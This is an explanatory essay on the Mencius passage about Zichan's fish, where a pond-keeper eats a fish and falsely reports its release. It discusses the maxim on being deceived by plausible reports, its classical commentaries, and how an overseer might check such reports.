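# Zichan's fish: Mencius on being deceived by a plausible report

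## What happens in the story, and why does Mencius tell it?

The story of Zichan's fish takes up about seventy-five Chinese characters in the *Mencius*, a classic of Confucian philosophy. Someone gives Zichan, the chief minister of the state of Zheng, a live fish, and he orders his pond-keeper to put it in the pond. The pond-keeper eats the fish and reports that it swam happily away. Zichan is delighted. Mencius concludes that a gentleman can be deceived by what is plausible, but is hard to trap with what is contrary to the Way. This report calls that conclusion "the maxim". "Gentleman" translates *junzi* (君子), the Confucian ideal of a morally cultivated person. The Way (*dao* 道) is the right course of conduct.

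Mencius tells the anecdote in the middle of an argument about a legendary king whose brother has just tried to murder him. The story's purpose is hard to see without knowing that argument.

### The people involved

Mencius (a Latin form of Mengzi, "Master Meng") was a Confucian philosopher who travelled from state to state urging rulers to govern by benevolence instead of force. Eno's *Mencius* (2016) dates his life to about 380 to 300 BC. *孟子與政治* ("Mencius and Politics"), an introduction to his political thought, reports two rival datings, 385 to 304 and 372 to 289. His disciples, or their disciples, probably compiled the book named after him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius*, and the scholar Zhao Qi edited and shortened it in the second century AD. It has seven books, each in two parts, A and B. The story of the fish is in 5A2, the second chapter of the first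 part of Book 5.

Book 5 is named after Wan Zhang, the disciple who asks most of the questions in it. The historian Sima Qian, writing around 100 BC, names him among the followers with whom Mencius produced the *Mencius* in retirement. Wan Zhang likes to ask Mencius about awkward old stories, such as whether the minister Yi Yin gained his introduction to a king by cooking, or whether Confucius lodged with a disreputable doctor. Mencius often replies that nothing of the kind happened, and he attributes one such story to people who are fond of strange things.

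Shun is one of the sage kings whom Confucians held up as models. In Chinese Notes' *Mencius 孟子*, Mencius places him more than a thousand years before King Wen of the Zhou dynasty. In the legend, the sovereign Yao picks Shun out while he is still working in the fields, gives him two daughters in marriage and eventually leaves him the throne. Shun's father Gusou, his mother and his half-brother Xiang all want him dead. In the chapter before the fish story, Mencius describes Shun weeping in the fields because his parents do not love him, while beautiful wives, riches and rank do nothing to console him. His longing for a kind word from a relative matters for what follows.

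Zichan, unlike Shun, is a historical figure. He was chief minister of Zheng, a small state with large neighbours, in the sixth century BC. Confucius called him a kind man. He was also known for his shrewdness, and the pond-keeper's joke depends on that reputation.

### Xiang comes for the lute

Wan Zhang opens 5A2 by asking about Shun's marriage. The *Book of Poetry* says that a man must inform his parents before he takes a wife, yet Shun, supposedly the model son, did not. Mencius replies that if Shun had told them, he could not have married. He would then have lost the greatest of human relations, that of man and woman living together, and come to resent his parents for it. Wan Zhang then asks why Yao did not tell them either, and Mencius answers that Yao also knew that telling them would prevent the marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the chapter as one of several places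 where Mencius insists that nobody should follow ritual inflexibly. Before the conversation reaches Zichan's fish, then, Mencius has already approved of a concealment, since he thinks Shun and Yao were right not to tell Shun's parents.

Wan Zhang then turns to the attempts on Shun's life. His parents sent him up to repair a granary and took away the ladder, and Gusou set the building on fire. Later they had him dig out a well. He got out, but they filled it in, thinking he was still inside.

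Xiang claimed credit for the plan and divided up the property. His parents could have the cattle, sheep and storehouses, and he would take the shield and spear, the bow, the lute and Shun's two wives. He went to Shun's house to collect his share and found Shun sitting on the couch, playing the lute.

Xiang said he had come because he was worried about his brother and had been thinking of him (鬱陶思君爾). He blushed as he said it (忸怩). Shun answered by inviting Xiang to help him govern his officers. In Wan Zhang's telling, Shun didn't accuse Xiang or ask him to explain himself.

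Wan Zhang asks whether Shun knew that Xiang meant to kill him. Mencius replies that Shun must have known, but that he was sad when Xiang was sad and glad when Xiang was glad. Wan Zhang then asks whether Shun was only pretending to be glad (偽喜).

This is a good question, and Mencius has left himself few ways to answer it. If Shun had not known about the plot, his joy at seeing his brother would be easy to understand, but he would be a poor judge of people for a sage. Mencius has just said that Shun knew. A man who beams at a visitor he knows came to rob his corpse looks like a hypocrite. Mencius could have dismissed the story as gossip, as he does with others that Wan Zhang brings him. Because he accepts it, he has to explain how Shun's joy could be real.

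### The fish

Mencius says "No" (否) and then tells the story. The Chinese Text Project's *Wan Zhang I* has the Chinese alongside a translation by James Legge, a nineteenth-century missionary. A plain paraphrase follows.

Somebody sent a live fish (生魚) to Zichan of Zheng, who told his pond-keeper to keep it in the pond. The pond-keeper cooked it (校人烹之), then came back to report (反命). He said the fish was still cramped and sluggish (圉圉) when he first let it go, but after a little while it was moving freely (洋洋), and then it swam off and was gone (攸然而逝). "It's where it belongs! It's where it belongs!" cried Zichan (得其所哉). The pond-keeper went out and asked who could call Zichan wise. He had already cooked and eaten the fish, he said, and Zichan exclaimed that it was where it belonged.

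圉圉 and 洋洋, which describe the fish's movements, are doubled words, a form classical Chinese uses to picture how something looks or moves. Neither has an exact English match. On its own 圉 can mean a stable or a pen, so 圉圉 suggests a fish that still moves as if penned in. Legge translates it as "embarrassed", which has misled modern readers. In his day the word could still mean hampered, as it does in "financially embarrassed", and he did not mean that the fish was ashamed. 洋洋 elsewhere describes broad, full water, and here it describes a fish that has found room to swim. 攸然 can suggest ease or speed. Legge chose "joyfully", which brings out how pleasant the news was meant to be. The last word, 逝, simply means that the fish went away.

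The pond-keeper could have said only that the fish was in the pond, which would have answered the order and been just as false. Instead he tells a short story with a beginning (始), an interval (少則) and an end, and it matches what one would expect of a real fish. A fish that has been carried about out of water hangs still when released, recovers, and then swims off. By starting with the fish in poor shape, the pond-keeper also avoids sounding too cheerful, and he comes across as a man who stood at the edge and watched until he was sure. His ending is convenient too, since nobody can point to a fish that has swum away. This is a plausible report, which from here on means an account that agrees with what the hearer knows and expects, whether or not it is true.

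It is also the account that Zichan wanted. The live fish was presumably a gift to be eaten, and he meant to spare it by having it put in the pond. His exclamation, 得其所, means to get one's proper place (Legge has the fish getting "into its element"). Zichan is pleased more that the fish is where it belongs than that a servant has carried out an order. He says it twice and asks no questions. Nakamura (中村, 2017), in *戦国期における子産像*, a study of how early Chinese texts portray Zichan, calls his part in the story comic, and the comedy depends on his warmth toward the fish.

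Mencius says in four characters that the pond-keeper cooked the fish, and only then gives the man's report, so the listener hears every detail of the fish's supposed recovery knowing that it is dead. Within the story, the truth comes out only because the pond-keeper tells it himself afterwards. Nobody inspects the pond or notices the smell of cooking. Mencius does not say whom the pond-keeper told, whether Zichan ever heard about it, or whether anyone punished the theft.

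### What the story does for Shun

Mencius uses the story to make a point about joy. There was no fish in the pond, but nobody would say that Zichan was pretending to be delighted. He heard good news, believed it and was glad. A feeling is feigned only if the person doesn't have it, and a person can have a feeling because of something false. So Wan Zhang is wrong to infer "Shun's joy was a lie" from "Xiang's affection was a lie", and Zichan's delight is the counterexample.

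Mencius then states the maxim (君子可欺以其方, followed by the half about the Way) and applies it to Shun. Xiang came in the manner of someone who loves his elder brother, so Shun sincerely believed him and was glad (誠信而喜之), and Mencius asks where the pretence is in that. Xiang corresponds to the pond-keeper, his "I was thinking of you" to the report, and Shun's welcome to Zichan's cry. The comparison is weak in one place, because Zichan had no idea that his fish was dead, whereas Mencius has already said that Shun knew what Xiang was. The fish story shows that joy at a false report can be sincere, but it does not by itself show that someone who knows better can still feel such joy. The next section considers whether Shun was deceived at all and what exactly the maxim means.

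In 5A2, Mencius is defending Shun and needs Zichan only as an example of someone honestly glad. He does not blame Zichan for believing the report or suggest what he should have done differently, and the general statement he draws from the case is about what can happen to a *gentleman*, which is hardly a reproach. He does not advise people in charge to look in the pond, though a reader who meets the anecdote on its own will naturally take it that way. Mencius did criticise Zichan's administration when that was his subject. In 4B2, which appears in the bilingual edition *《孟子》(二)中·英对照版*, he discusses Zichan's habit of taking people across two rivers in his own carriage. Mencius says this was kind but showed that Zichan did not understand government. A competent minister, he says, gets the footbridges finished by the eleventh month and the carriage bridges by the twelfth, so that nobody has to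 wade.

Shun was glad to see Xiang, but he did not let him govern. In 5A3 Wan Zhang complains that Shun, once on the throne, made this would-be murderer prince of Youbi, and asks what its people had done to deserve him. Mencius answers that Xiang could do nothing there. Shun appointed an officer to run the territory and hand over its revenues, and had his brother come to court continually because he wanted to see him. At the lute, Shun had offered to let Xiang govern for him, but Xiang ended up with only a title and an income. Mencius evidently saw no conflict between loving Xiang and protecting the people of Youbi from him.

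### Where the story comes from

Mencius gives no source for the story, which has the shape of a joke about a clever man. He begins with "formerly" (昔者), the usual opening for an old tale, and names neither the giver of the fish nor the pond-keeper. The events, if they happened at all, took place well over a century before his time, and they include a private boast that somebody would have had to overhear and repeat.

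Nakamura's survey quotes the story only from the *Mencius*, though it also draws on the *Zuo zhuan* (the chronicle with the fullest account of Zichan's career), the *Analects*, several later philosophers, and a bamboo manuscript about Zichan from roughly Mencius's lifetime. This is some evidence that the *Mencius* is the oldest surviving source, though not strong evidence, since Nakamura was studying Zichan's reputation for kindness and had no particular reason to look for earlier versions of the story.

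Nakamura concludes that thinkers of the period took from Zichan's life whatever suited their arguments, which makes it quite believable that the fish story was invented, or at least heavily selected. In the *Han Feizi*, a work of the school that wanted government by strict law, Zichan is an able reformer whom the people foolishly abuse. In the Daoist *Zhuangzi*, he is a snob who will not leave a room alongside a man with a mutilated foot. Mencius may have heard the fish story, improved it or made it up. To answer Wan Zhang, he needed only an example of someone sincerely glad about something untrue, and an invented example would work as well as a real one.

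## What does it mean to be deceived by what is plausible?

The maxim is thirteen characters long: 君子可欺以其方，難罔以非其道. Word for word, it reads "gentleman, can be, deceived, by, its, *fang*; hard, to trap, by, not, its, Way". Most of the disagreement about it is over *fang* (方), though the smaller words matter too.

*Qi* (欺) is the ordinary verb for deceiving or cheating. *Wang* (罔) is stronger. The character can also mean a net, and Mencius says elsewhere that rulers who leave people destitute and then punish them for the resulting crimes are netting the people (罔民). A note in the bilingual edition of the *Analects*, *《论语》(二)中·英对照版*, explains *wang* as "to confuse, to make a fool of". A victim of either ends up believing something false, but a victim of *wang* ought to have seen through it.

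Legge's version, in the Chinese Text Project's text, says the superior man may be "imposed on by what seems to be as it ought ..." but "cannot be entrapped" by what is contrary to right principle. "Cannot" is too strong, since 難 means only "hard". Van Norden (2008), in *Mengzi With Selections from Traditional Commentaries*, has "difficult to trap him". He also takes 其 to mean "his" instead of "its", so that what deceives the gentleman is "in line with his path". On this reading, the lie works because it fits what the particular victim cares about. Zichan wants the fish to live and Shun wants his brother to love him, and each liar tells a story that fits that wish. In Legge's version the gentleman's own character matters less, and a lie could deceive anybody who knows how things normally go.

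The first half of the maxim later became a set phrase. The *Dictionary of Chinese Idioms* from Taiwan's Ministry of Education defines 欺以其方 as "to deceive people, one must be reasonable", which is advice on how to deceive, although the original remark was about honest men.

### "Kind" or "way"

Zhao Qi wrote the oldest surviving commentary on the *Mencius* while in hiding. According to Legge's *The Life and Works of Mencius* (1875), he had fled a powerful minister, whose party took revenge on his family. He used a false name, so he must have had to give plausible accounts of himself. He was selling cakes in a market when a stranger took him home and hid him behind a double wall for several years.

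Zhao Qi glosses *fang* as "kind" (類). On this reading, a false report is believed because it is of the same kind as true ones. Servants do put fish in ponds and report back, and younger brothers do say that they have missed their elders. The hearer recognises the kind of report and has no reason to question this particular one.

The twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi glosses *fang* as "way" (道), the word that ends the maxim. He explains that to deceive a gentleman is to mislead him with something that reason allows (理之所有), and to trap him is to blind him with something that reason excludes (理之所無). For Zhu Xi, *li* (理), translated here as "reason", means the pattern that makes each thing what it is, so it covers how fish behave as well as how brothers ought to behave. Legge reports that Zhu Xi's commentary was the test of orthodoxy in the state examinations from 1315, so generations of officials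 learned this reading of the maxim.

The Qing scholar Jiao Xun went back to the older commentary. In *仁智并显与旁通时行*, a study of his political thought, Wang Qinling (2024) describes his *Correct Meaning of Mencius* as built on Zhao Qi's notes, with material from more than sixty Qing scholars. Jiao Xun therefore starts from "kind", and he treats the meaning of a disputed word first as a question for philology and only then as one for moral theory. In *論焦循「以訓詁明義理」之解經方法及其漢宋學之抉擇*, Wu Minghui (2018) finds that Jiao Xun's loyalty to early glosses sometimes gets in the way of the philosophy he hoped to recover through them, although he was willing to quote Zhu Xi as a supplement.

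The wording of 5A2 gives Zhu Xi some support. When Mencius applies the maxim to Xiang, he says Xiang came by the *way* (道) of loving an elder brother, where one would expect him to repeat *fang*. But Zhao Qi's gloss fits the pond-keeper more easily, because there is nothing especially moral about a fish recovering its strength.

The reading of *fang* also affects which lies are most likely to deceive the gentleman. If it means "kind", a false report of bad conduct can be as plausible as one of good conduct, since theft is as familiar as obedience. If it means the *right* way, he is most easily deceived by false reports of good conduct. In both of Mencius's examples, everyone in the false story has behaved well: the servant did as he was told, the fish thrived, and the brother was worried. Zhu Xi does not conclude that the gentleman is especially vulnerable to good reports, and his "reason"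 is broad enough to avoid that conclusion, but the examples tend to support it.

Neither gloss protects the gentleman against a false but plausible story. Zichan would not have believed the pond-keeper if he had said that the fish grew wings. But an honest servant who had put the fish in the water could have given the same report as the pond-keeper, word for word, so even an expert could not tell the thief from the honest servant by judging the report's content. Knowing more about fish would only help rule out some clumsier lies.

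### The man in the well

Confucius had already distinguished deceiving from trapping. In *Analects* 6.26 (6.24 in some editions), his disciple Zai Wo asks whether a benevolent man, told that someone is in the well, would go in after him. (The text literally has "benevolence", 仁, in the well, but Zhu Xi follows an earlier scholar in reading it as 人, "a person", which sounds the same.) Confucius asks why he should do that. He says the gentleman can be made to go to the well (逝) but not to sink himself in it (陷), and can be deceived (欺) but not trapped (罔).

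The two verbs are the same as in the maxim, and Mencius, who revered Confucius, was probably echoing him. But Mencius softened the second half by saying that it is hard to trap the gentleman, where Confucius says that nobody can.

Zhu Xi explains the two verbs here in the same terms as in 5A2. He then gives a practical reason not to jump into a well to rescue someone: a person at the top can rescue someone at the bottom, but a person who jumps in can't rescue anybody. He says this is so obvious that a benevolent man would not be foolish enough to miss it, however anxious he was to help.

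The story in this case is plausible, since people do fall into wells. Zai Wo's benevolent man should believe it and run to look, and if he finds nobody there he has lost a few minutes. Jumping in would be unreasonable even if the story were true. So the protection Confucius has in mind covers the gentleman's conduct more than his beliefs. A liar can get him to the edge of the well, because a good man would go there on hearing such news, but to get him to jump in, the liar would have to make him forget what rescuing someone involves.

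Mencius's version of the maxim is usually read as a claim that a gentleman will believe a plausible story, such as the one about the fish, more easily than an absurd one. But Mencius never gives an example of the second half. He may have meant the maxim as Confucius did, in which case it means that a false report can make a gentleman happy, or send him on a useless errand, much more easily than it can make him do something wrong.

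### What Shun knew

Zichan had no reason to doubt his pond-keeper, but Shun knew about the plot and, Mencius says, sincerely believed Xiang all the same.

Other details make this harder to accept. Xiang was blushing as he spoke. Mencius says in 4A15 that a man's pupils cannot hide his wickedness, and that nobody can stay hidden from someone who listens to him and watches his eyes. Shun was also capable of suspicion, at least in Sima Qian's account, which Van Norden quotes in a note. In it, Shun floats down from the burning granary with a pair of conical hats, and he digs a secret side tunnel out of the well before his father and Xiang fill it in. Sima Qian wrote much later, so these details can't settle what Mencius had in mind, but they show that an early reader imagined Shun knew what his relatives intended.

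Zhu Xi answers that Shun knew Xiang had planned to kill him but did not know that Xiang's show of affection was false. According to the comments that Van Norden translates, Xiang hated Shun and had never before come to his house, so Shun was delighted simply to see him there, and the feelings between brothers "naturally cannot be stopped". Shun could know about the plot and still believe the affection without contradiction, because people can regret a terrible act within an hour of attempting it. He could even have taken Xiang's blush for a sign of shame.

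That makes Shun's belief possible but not reasonable, because Xiang had tried to murder him that same day, which is very good evidence that Xiang's concern wasn't genuine. Van Norden accepts this. He suggests that Shun perhaps "convinced himself" that Xiang looked sad out of remorse and had come to mourn him. Van Norden calls this a "cognitive error" and thinks that Mencius and Zhu Xi both found it highly admirable, because they judged an action by the character it expresses. Mencius himself says only, in 5A2, that Shun's joy was not a pretence.

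Joonho Lee goes further in *Self-Deception in Mengzi 5A2* (*Dao*, 2026). He argues against the view, common among modern followers of Aristotle, that acting virtuously requires accurate beliefs about the situation and about what is worth doing in it. A brave person, for example, has to judge the danger accurately. Lee calls this view the truth thesis of virtue. He argues that Shun's state of mind is best understood as involving self-deception. Since Mencius holds Shun up as a model, it follows that for Mencius being virtuous can have an "epistemic cost": a good person may believe things less accurately *because* he is good. Lee's earlier paper, *Temptation in Mengzi 1A7* (2024), argues similarly against the view that nobody highly vulnerable to temptation can be virtuous.

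Lee's reading has the merit of taking both of Mencius's statements at face value. On this reading, Shun both knew and believed, and the conflict was within him. But if Shun deceived himself, Xiang's lie contributed very little, and Zichan, who was simply fooled by a competent liar, is a poor parallel. The maxim is about what other people can do to a gentleman. Lee has to suppose either that Mencius chose a bad example or that he wanted it only to show that joy at something false can be real. The second is quite possible, since that was the question Wan Zhang had asked.

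There is also a Confucian objection to Lee. The *Great Learning*, another classic on which Zhu Xi commented, explains making one's intentions sincere (誠) as not deceiving oneself (毋自欺), using the same *qi* as the maxim. Mencius says that Shun believed *sincerely*, with the same 誠. *Self-deception, Sincerity, and Zhu Xi's Last Word* (2015) describes how Zhu Xi struggled with the subject of self-deception and was still revising his commentary on it on his deathbed. His final view was that a self-deceiver tacitly allows thoughts that run against his own ethical beliefs, which puts his integrity at risk. Zhu Xi could hardly have accepted a sage who did that, which may be why he was so careful to say exactly what Shun did not know. The objection to Lee is limited, however, because Zhu Xi lived some fifteen centuries after Mencius, and his self-deceiver makes excuses for his own bad impulses, whereas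 Lee's Shun thinks too well of his brother.

A third approach is to stop looking for a coherent psychology. In *What Is Shun's Awful Family Doing in the Mencius?*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog *Warp, Weft, and Way*, a contributor called Dan argues that whoever wrote 5A2 and 5A3 would much rather not have dealt with these stories. Pious moralists did not control the legends about Shun, some of which made him look bad, so the writer tried to improve his image. Dan compares the passages in which Mencius has to explain away his own conduct, such as his apparent approval of an invasion that turned out brutally. If this is right, the maxim is there to make an embarrassing legend more acceptable, and we can't expect to learn from it what Shun "really" believed.

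Dan admits he has no very concrete evidence beyond this pattern of defensiveness and how badly Shun comes across. One of the replies makes the good objection that early Chinese thinkers freely adjusted the stories they inherited, so Mencius could have adopted a version he liked better. Mencius does flatly deny several other stories in the same book. Dan responds that a well-known legend may not have been so easy to rewrite. The same critic also points out that people often build systems because they need to defend something awkward, citing Aquinas, whose treatment of Aristotle's categories owed much to the need to defend the eucharist. This seems right. Even if Mencius came up with the maxim to get Shun out of trouble, it could still be true, and it plainly is true in Zichan's case.

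Of these readings, Zhu Xi's assumes the least and keeps the chapter consistent, but whether it makes Xiang's greeting plausible depends on the standard used. The greeting was certainly the kind of thing a younger brother says, which is all that Zhao Qi's gloss requires, but it did not agree with what Shun knew about Xiang. A plausible report, in the sense used here, has to agree with what the hearer knows, so the pond-keeper's account was plausible and Xiang's greeting was not. Lee and Van Norden seem to be right that Shun's love for Xiang made up for the greeting's implausibility.

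### When is it no fault to be deceived?

Mencius faced almost the same puzzle in 2B9 (*Gong Sun Chou II* in the Chinese Text Project). The state of Qi had occupied its neighbour Yan, and the people of Yan had rebelled. The king of Qi was ashamed to face Mencius, so a courtier named Chen Jia offered to excuse him by citing the Duke of Zhou, a founder of the Zhou dynasty whom Confucians counted among the sages. The Duke had put his elder brother Guan Shu in charge of the conquered people of Yin, and Guan Shu had joined them in revolt. Chen Jia reasoned that the Duke was not benevolent if he had known this would happen and not wise if he hadn't, and that if even a sage fell short, nobody could expect much of a king.

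Wan Zhang had posed a similar dilemma about Shun, but here Mencius gives the opposite answer, that the Duke did not know. Chen Jia asks whether this means that sages make mistakes. Mencius replies that the Duke was Guan Shu's younger brother, and asks whether the Duke's mistake was not natural (不亦宜乎).

Mencius does call the Duke's appointment an error (過), and it led to a war. But he considers the error natural, because a younger brother ought not to expect treason from an elder one. To avoid it, the Duke would have had to be more suspicious than Mencius thinks a brother should be. Mencius then criticizes Chen Jia. He says that when the gentlemen of old went wrong, they put it right, and their errors were like eclipses, which everyone could see and everyone watched pass. The gentlemen of the present persist in their errors and invent justifications for them.

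Mencius never states a rule, but his cases suggest that being deceived by what is plausible shows nothing bad about a person's character. Zichan and the Duke of Zhou each did what would have been right if things had been as they seemed, and neither is shown to have had a reason for doubt. The same is true of the benevolent man who runs to the well. Being deceived in such cases may even show something good, since a person whom no one could deceive would have to turn away many honest servants and loyal brothers. The Duke's case adds that an innocent mistake must still be corrected openly once it comes to light.

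Shun fits this less well, because he had a very strong reason to doubt. If he escapes blame, it is because believing Xiang led only to a warm welcome and harmed nobody, and because he later kept real power out of Xiang's hands. The Duke of Zhou was less credulous, but his mistake did far more harm because he had given his brother a province to watch over. A mistake that is natural for a brother to make can still be ruinous when he is also regent. Mencius, who is defending the Duke's character, does not say here how a regent might have caught it sooner.

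## Could Zichan have found out, and should he have tried?

Mencius never says whether Zichan could have found out what happened to his fish. Nothing in the story would have stopped him from going to the pond, looking in the kitchen for a warm pot and some bones, or asking who else had been nearby.

So Zichan had an unchecked report, which is different from an uncheckable one. A check is any way of learning what happened without relying on the reporter's word. A report is unchecked if the overseer (the person who gives a task and has to judge whether it was done) has not used a check. It is uncheckable if he has no check to use, or if every check he has would give the same result whether the report were true or false. Looking into a large, muddy pond full of other fish comes close to being a check of that last kind. Zichan probably could not have made out the fish either way, and the pond-keeper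 had already told him that it swam off.

Zichan would also have had to check soon, since bones and ashes might have exposed the theft within the hour but probably not a week later. Before handing over the fish, he could have made the report easier to check by asking the keeper to leave it overnight in a basket at the edge of the pond, or to release it while a second servant watched. Sometimes a report can't be checked only because nobody planned for checking when they set the task.

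### What the report was worth

The pond-keeper's account should have done little to change Zichan's view of his honesty, because a thief would be about as likely to tell it as an honest man. Suppose, for illustration, that Zichan starts out 90% sure that the keeper is honest. Of 1,000 such keepers, 900 put the fish in the pond and 100 eat it. If 95% of each group say that the fish revived, Zichan hears the story from 855 honest men and 95 thieves. Honest men still make up 90% of those telling it (855 out of 950), so the charming details about the fish's recovery are no evidence of honesty.

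Now suppose he asks for proof, such as a look at the fish in its basket. An honest keeper can supply it 95% of the time, and a thief only 10% of the time, perhaps by borrowing another fish. This time 855 honest men and 10 thieves satisfy him, so a keeper who produces the proof is about 99% likely to be honest. The improvement comes entirely from the gap between 95% and 10%. If thieves could easily borrow a fish, the proof would be little better evidence than the story.

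A ruler in the *Han Feizi* does check, and his check fails for this reason. Qin was attacking the state of Han, which was about to buy peace and join Qin against Chu. The king of Chu promised to send Han troops and invited its envoys to come and see them. He drew up chariots along the road and told the envoy to report that they were about to cross the border. The ruler of Han was delighted. A minister objected that Chu's help existed only in name, but the ruler called off the peace and sent messenger after messenger to hurry the troops. None came, and Han lost the city of Yiyang. The envoy had presumably described what he saw honestly, but Chu could put on the same display whether or not it meant to fight.

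If Zichan's 90% rested on years of good reports from this keeper, none of which he had checked, it was much less justified than it seemed. The *Han Feizi* warns that a ruler who does not cross-check (參驗) will believe what a favourite tells him today because what the favourite said before agreed with the ruler's own views. In another chapter, rain brings down a rich man's wall in the state of Song. His son and an old neighbour both warn him that thieves will get in if he does not rebuild it. Thieves come that night, and the family admires the son's intelligence but suspects the neighbour. The family judged the two men only by what it already thought of them, since both had given the same warning.

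### How often would he have to look?

Zichan did not need to catch every theft, provided that the keeper expected him to catch enough of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fish is worth 1 to the keeper and the penalty for stealing it is 10. The keeper has eaten the fish, so he keeps the benefit even if Zichan finds out. Theft stops paying when

(how often Zichan checks) × (chance that a check reveals the loss) × 10 > 1.

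If a check reveals the loss half the time, Zichan has to check more than one fish in five to deter theft. If it reveals the loss only 5% of the time, as might be true of looking into the muddy pond, the expected penalty is 0.5 even if he checks every fish, so stealing is still worthwhile. He would then need a penalty above 20 or a better check.

A heavy penalty for failing an unreliable check also falls on honest people. In the earlier example, 5% of the honest keepers could not produce the fish, because fish die and herons eat them. Out of 1,000 keepers, 45 honest men and 90 thieves would fail the test, so a third of those who fail would be innocent. If Zichan fined everyone who failed ten times the value of a fish, an honest keeper tested every time would lose, on average, half the value of a fish for each one he looked after.

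Zichan would not have to test every fish, though. The basket exposes nine thieves in ten, so testing one fish in eight would leave a thief worse off on average than an honest keeper, even though honest keepers are sometimes fined too. An honest keeper's average loss would fall to a sixteenth of a fish. This assumes that a keeper thinks only about meals and fines and knows how often Zichan checks, and real keepers are more complicated. But improving the check does more good here than using a poor one constantly.

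The *Han Feizi* has a much grimmer example of the harm suspicion can do. A man named He found an uncut piece of jade in the mountains of Chu and presented it to the king. The king's jade-worker looked at it and said it was ordinary stone, so the king cut off He's left foot for fraud. He tried again under the next king and lost the other foot in the same way. Under a third king he sat weeping at the base of the mountain until the king sent someone to ask why, when plenty of other men had lost their feet. He said it was because people called a jewel a stone and an honest man a liar. This king had the stone worked and found the jade.

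Both of the earlier kings had checked, but they imposed a terrible penalty based only on an expert's glance, when cutting the stone would have settled the question.

### Noticing without accusing

In *The Analects of Confucius* 5.10, Confucius says he began checking people's conduct because of his disciple Zai Wo, the same man who asked about the person in the well. He finds Zai Wo napping in the daytime and compares him to rotten wood that nobody can carve. He says he used to hear what people said and trust that they would act accordingly, but now he listens and then observes what they do.

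It seems a little unfair that the other disciples lost their teacher's trust because one man took a nap. But the new policy was easy for Confucius to follow, since he spent his days among his students and could see what they did. Zichan was a chief minister and did not live beside his pond, so he could not check a report about it as easily.

*Analects* 14.31 limits how far the suspicion should go. In it, Confucius praises the person who does not presume that others are deceiving him or expect them to act in bad faith, yet is the first to notice when they do, though he does not explain how to do this.

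A story at the end of Book 4 of the *Mencius*, in Chinese Notes' *離婁下 Li Lou II*, offers one possible answer. A man of Qi lives with his wife and a concubine. Whenever he goes out, he comes home full of wine and meat and says he has been dining with the rich and honourable. His wife remarks to the concubine that no people of distinction ever visit the house. She gets up early and follows him through the city, where nobody stops to talk to him, and out to the tombs beyond the eastern wall. He begs there for the leftovers of people's sacrifices, going from one party to the next until he is full. The two women are weeping in the courtyard when he strolls in, as proud as ever and unaware that he has been found out.

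Mencius tells the story to mock how men pursue wealth and rank, and he does not blame the wife. Her suspicion began with a fact that did not fit her husband's account, so she was not presuming deceit, and the check took her one morning. Mencius seems to have been relaxed about being watched himself. Just before this story, an officer tells him that the king has sent people to spy on him, to see whether he is really different from other men. The verb for spying, 瞷, is the one the wife uses for following her husband. Mencius replies that even Yao and Shun were the same as other men.

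Zichan had no clue like the missing visitors. A husband who claims day after day to dine out in grand company gives his wife many chances to notice something odd, but the pond-keeper had to tell only one story about one fish, and its details were consistent. By the standard of 14.31, Zichan did nothing wrong by not suspecting him. But someone who checks a story only after noticing a discrepancy will miss lies that are consistent.

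### The weeping woman

The "Nan san" (難三) chapter of the *Han Feizi* portrays Zichan as very perceptive. Driving out one morning, he hears a woman weeping and stops to listen. He sends an officer to seize and question her, and learns that she has strangled her husband. When his driver later asks how he knew, Zichan explains that people are anxious when someone they love falls ill, afraid as death approaches, and sad once it has come. He suspected the woman because her husband was already dead, yet she sounded afraid.

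The critic who comments on the story in the *Han Feizi* does not admire this, though most readers would. He says that if Zichan has to hear every crime with his own ears, Zheng will catch very few criminals. He thinks Zichan should have relied on the officials responsible for such cases, and on comparing evidence from different sources, instead of wearing himself out being clever, because there is too much in the world for one man to know. He quotes a saying that even the great archer Yi could not promise to hit every sparrow that flew past, but that if the whole world were a net, no sparrow would escape.

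An earlier chapter of the *Han Feizi* adds that a ruler who inspects every office himself will run out of time and strength. His subordinates will also dress up whatever he looks at or listens to.

Mencius makes nearly the same complaint in 4B2, about Zichan's carriage and the missing bridges. He says that a governor who tries to please everybody one at a time will find the days too short (日亦不足). The *Han Feizi* uses almost the same words about the ruler who inspects everything (日不足). The two books agree about very little, but both have Zichan doing himself what calls for a standing arrangement. By that reasoning, a chief minister who went down to the pond after every gift of fish would be repeating the carriage mistake, and would do better to post a second servant there.

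It is doubtful that the real Zichan deserved this criticism. Nakamura argues that the picture of him as kind but a poor administrator comes from Mencius and later Confucians. A passage in the *Book of Rites* compares him to a mother who can feed people but cannot teach them. The eleventh-century writer Su Zhe objected that Zichan had exercised his kindness through ritual and law. According to the *Zuo zhuan*, he marked out the fields with ditches and organised households into groups of five. After a year the people chanted that they would help anyone who killed him, but after three years they asked who could succeed him.

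Han Fei's own remedy is to match words to results. A minister says what he will do, and the ruler gives him the task, then rewards or punishes him according to whether the result matches what he said. This works well for granaries and battles, where the ruler can see the result. It would not have helped Zichan much with a fish that had supposedly swum away, unless he had first arranged a way to see the result.

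Han Fei would also have disliked Zichan's delight. He advises a ruler to hide his wishes, because ministers who know them will adapt their behavior to please him, and he warns that subordinates take advantage of a ruler who is fond of sparing life. The pond-keeper knew from the order what news would please Zichan. However, the bamboo manuscript that Nakamura discusses praises Zichan for this kind of reserve, saying that nobody could tell what he desired.

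In the *Zuo zhuan*, too, Zichan is harder to fool than in the fish story. When he sends the chief historian to appoint a nobleman named Bo Shi as a minister, Bo Shi refuses. Once the historian has gone, Bo Shi asks for the appointment again, refuses it again, and accepts only on the third offer. Zichan dislikes him for this performance but still gives him the rank next to his own. He had earlier given Bo Shi a town in return for his services, saying that it is hard for people to have no desires, and that it was better to let them have what they wanted and insist that they finish the job. By the same reasoning, he might have given his pond-keeper a fish now and then.

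### Could not, could not bear to, did not dare

Zichan's shrewdness became proverbial. Chapter 126 of Sima Qian's *Records of the Historian* (*Shiji*) quotes a saying about three governors, in a part that a later scholar added. According to the saying, the people could not deceive Zichan when he governed Zheng, could not bear to deceive Zijian when he governed Shanfu, and did not dare to deceive Ximen Bao when he governed Ye.

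The same chapter explains why the people of Ye did not dare to deceive Ximen Bao. The local shamans and elders collected money every year to drown a girl as a bride for the river god. Ximen Bao attended the ceremony, announced that the girl was not pretty enough, and had his men throw the chief shaman into the river to tell the god that a prettier one would come later. When the shaman did not return, he sent some of her pupils and then one of the elders after her, and nobody in Ye mentioned the god's marriage again.

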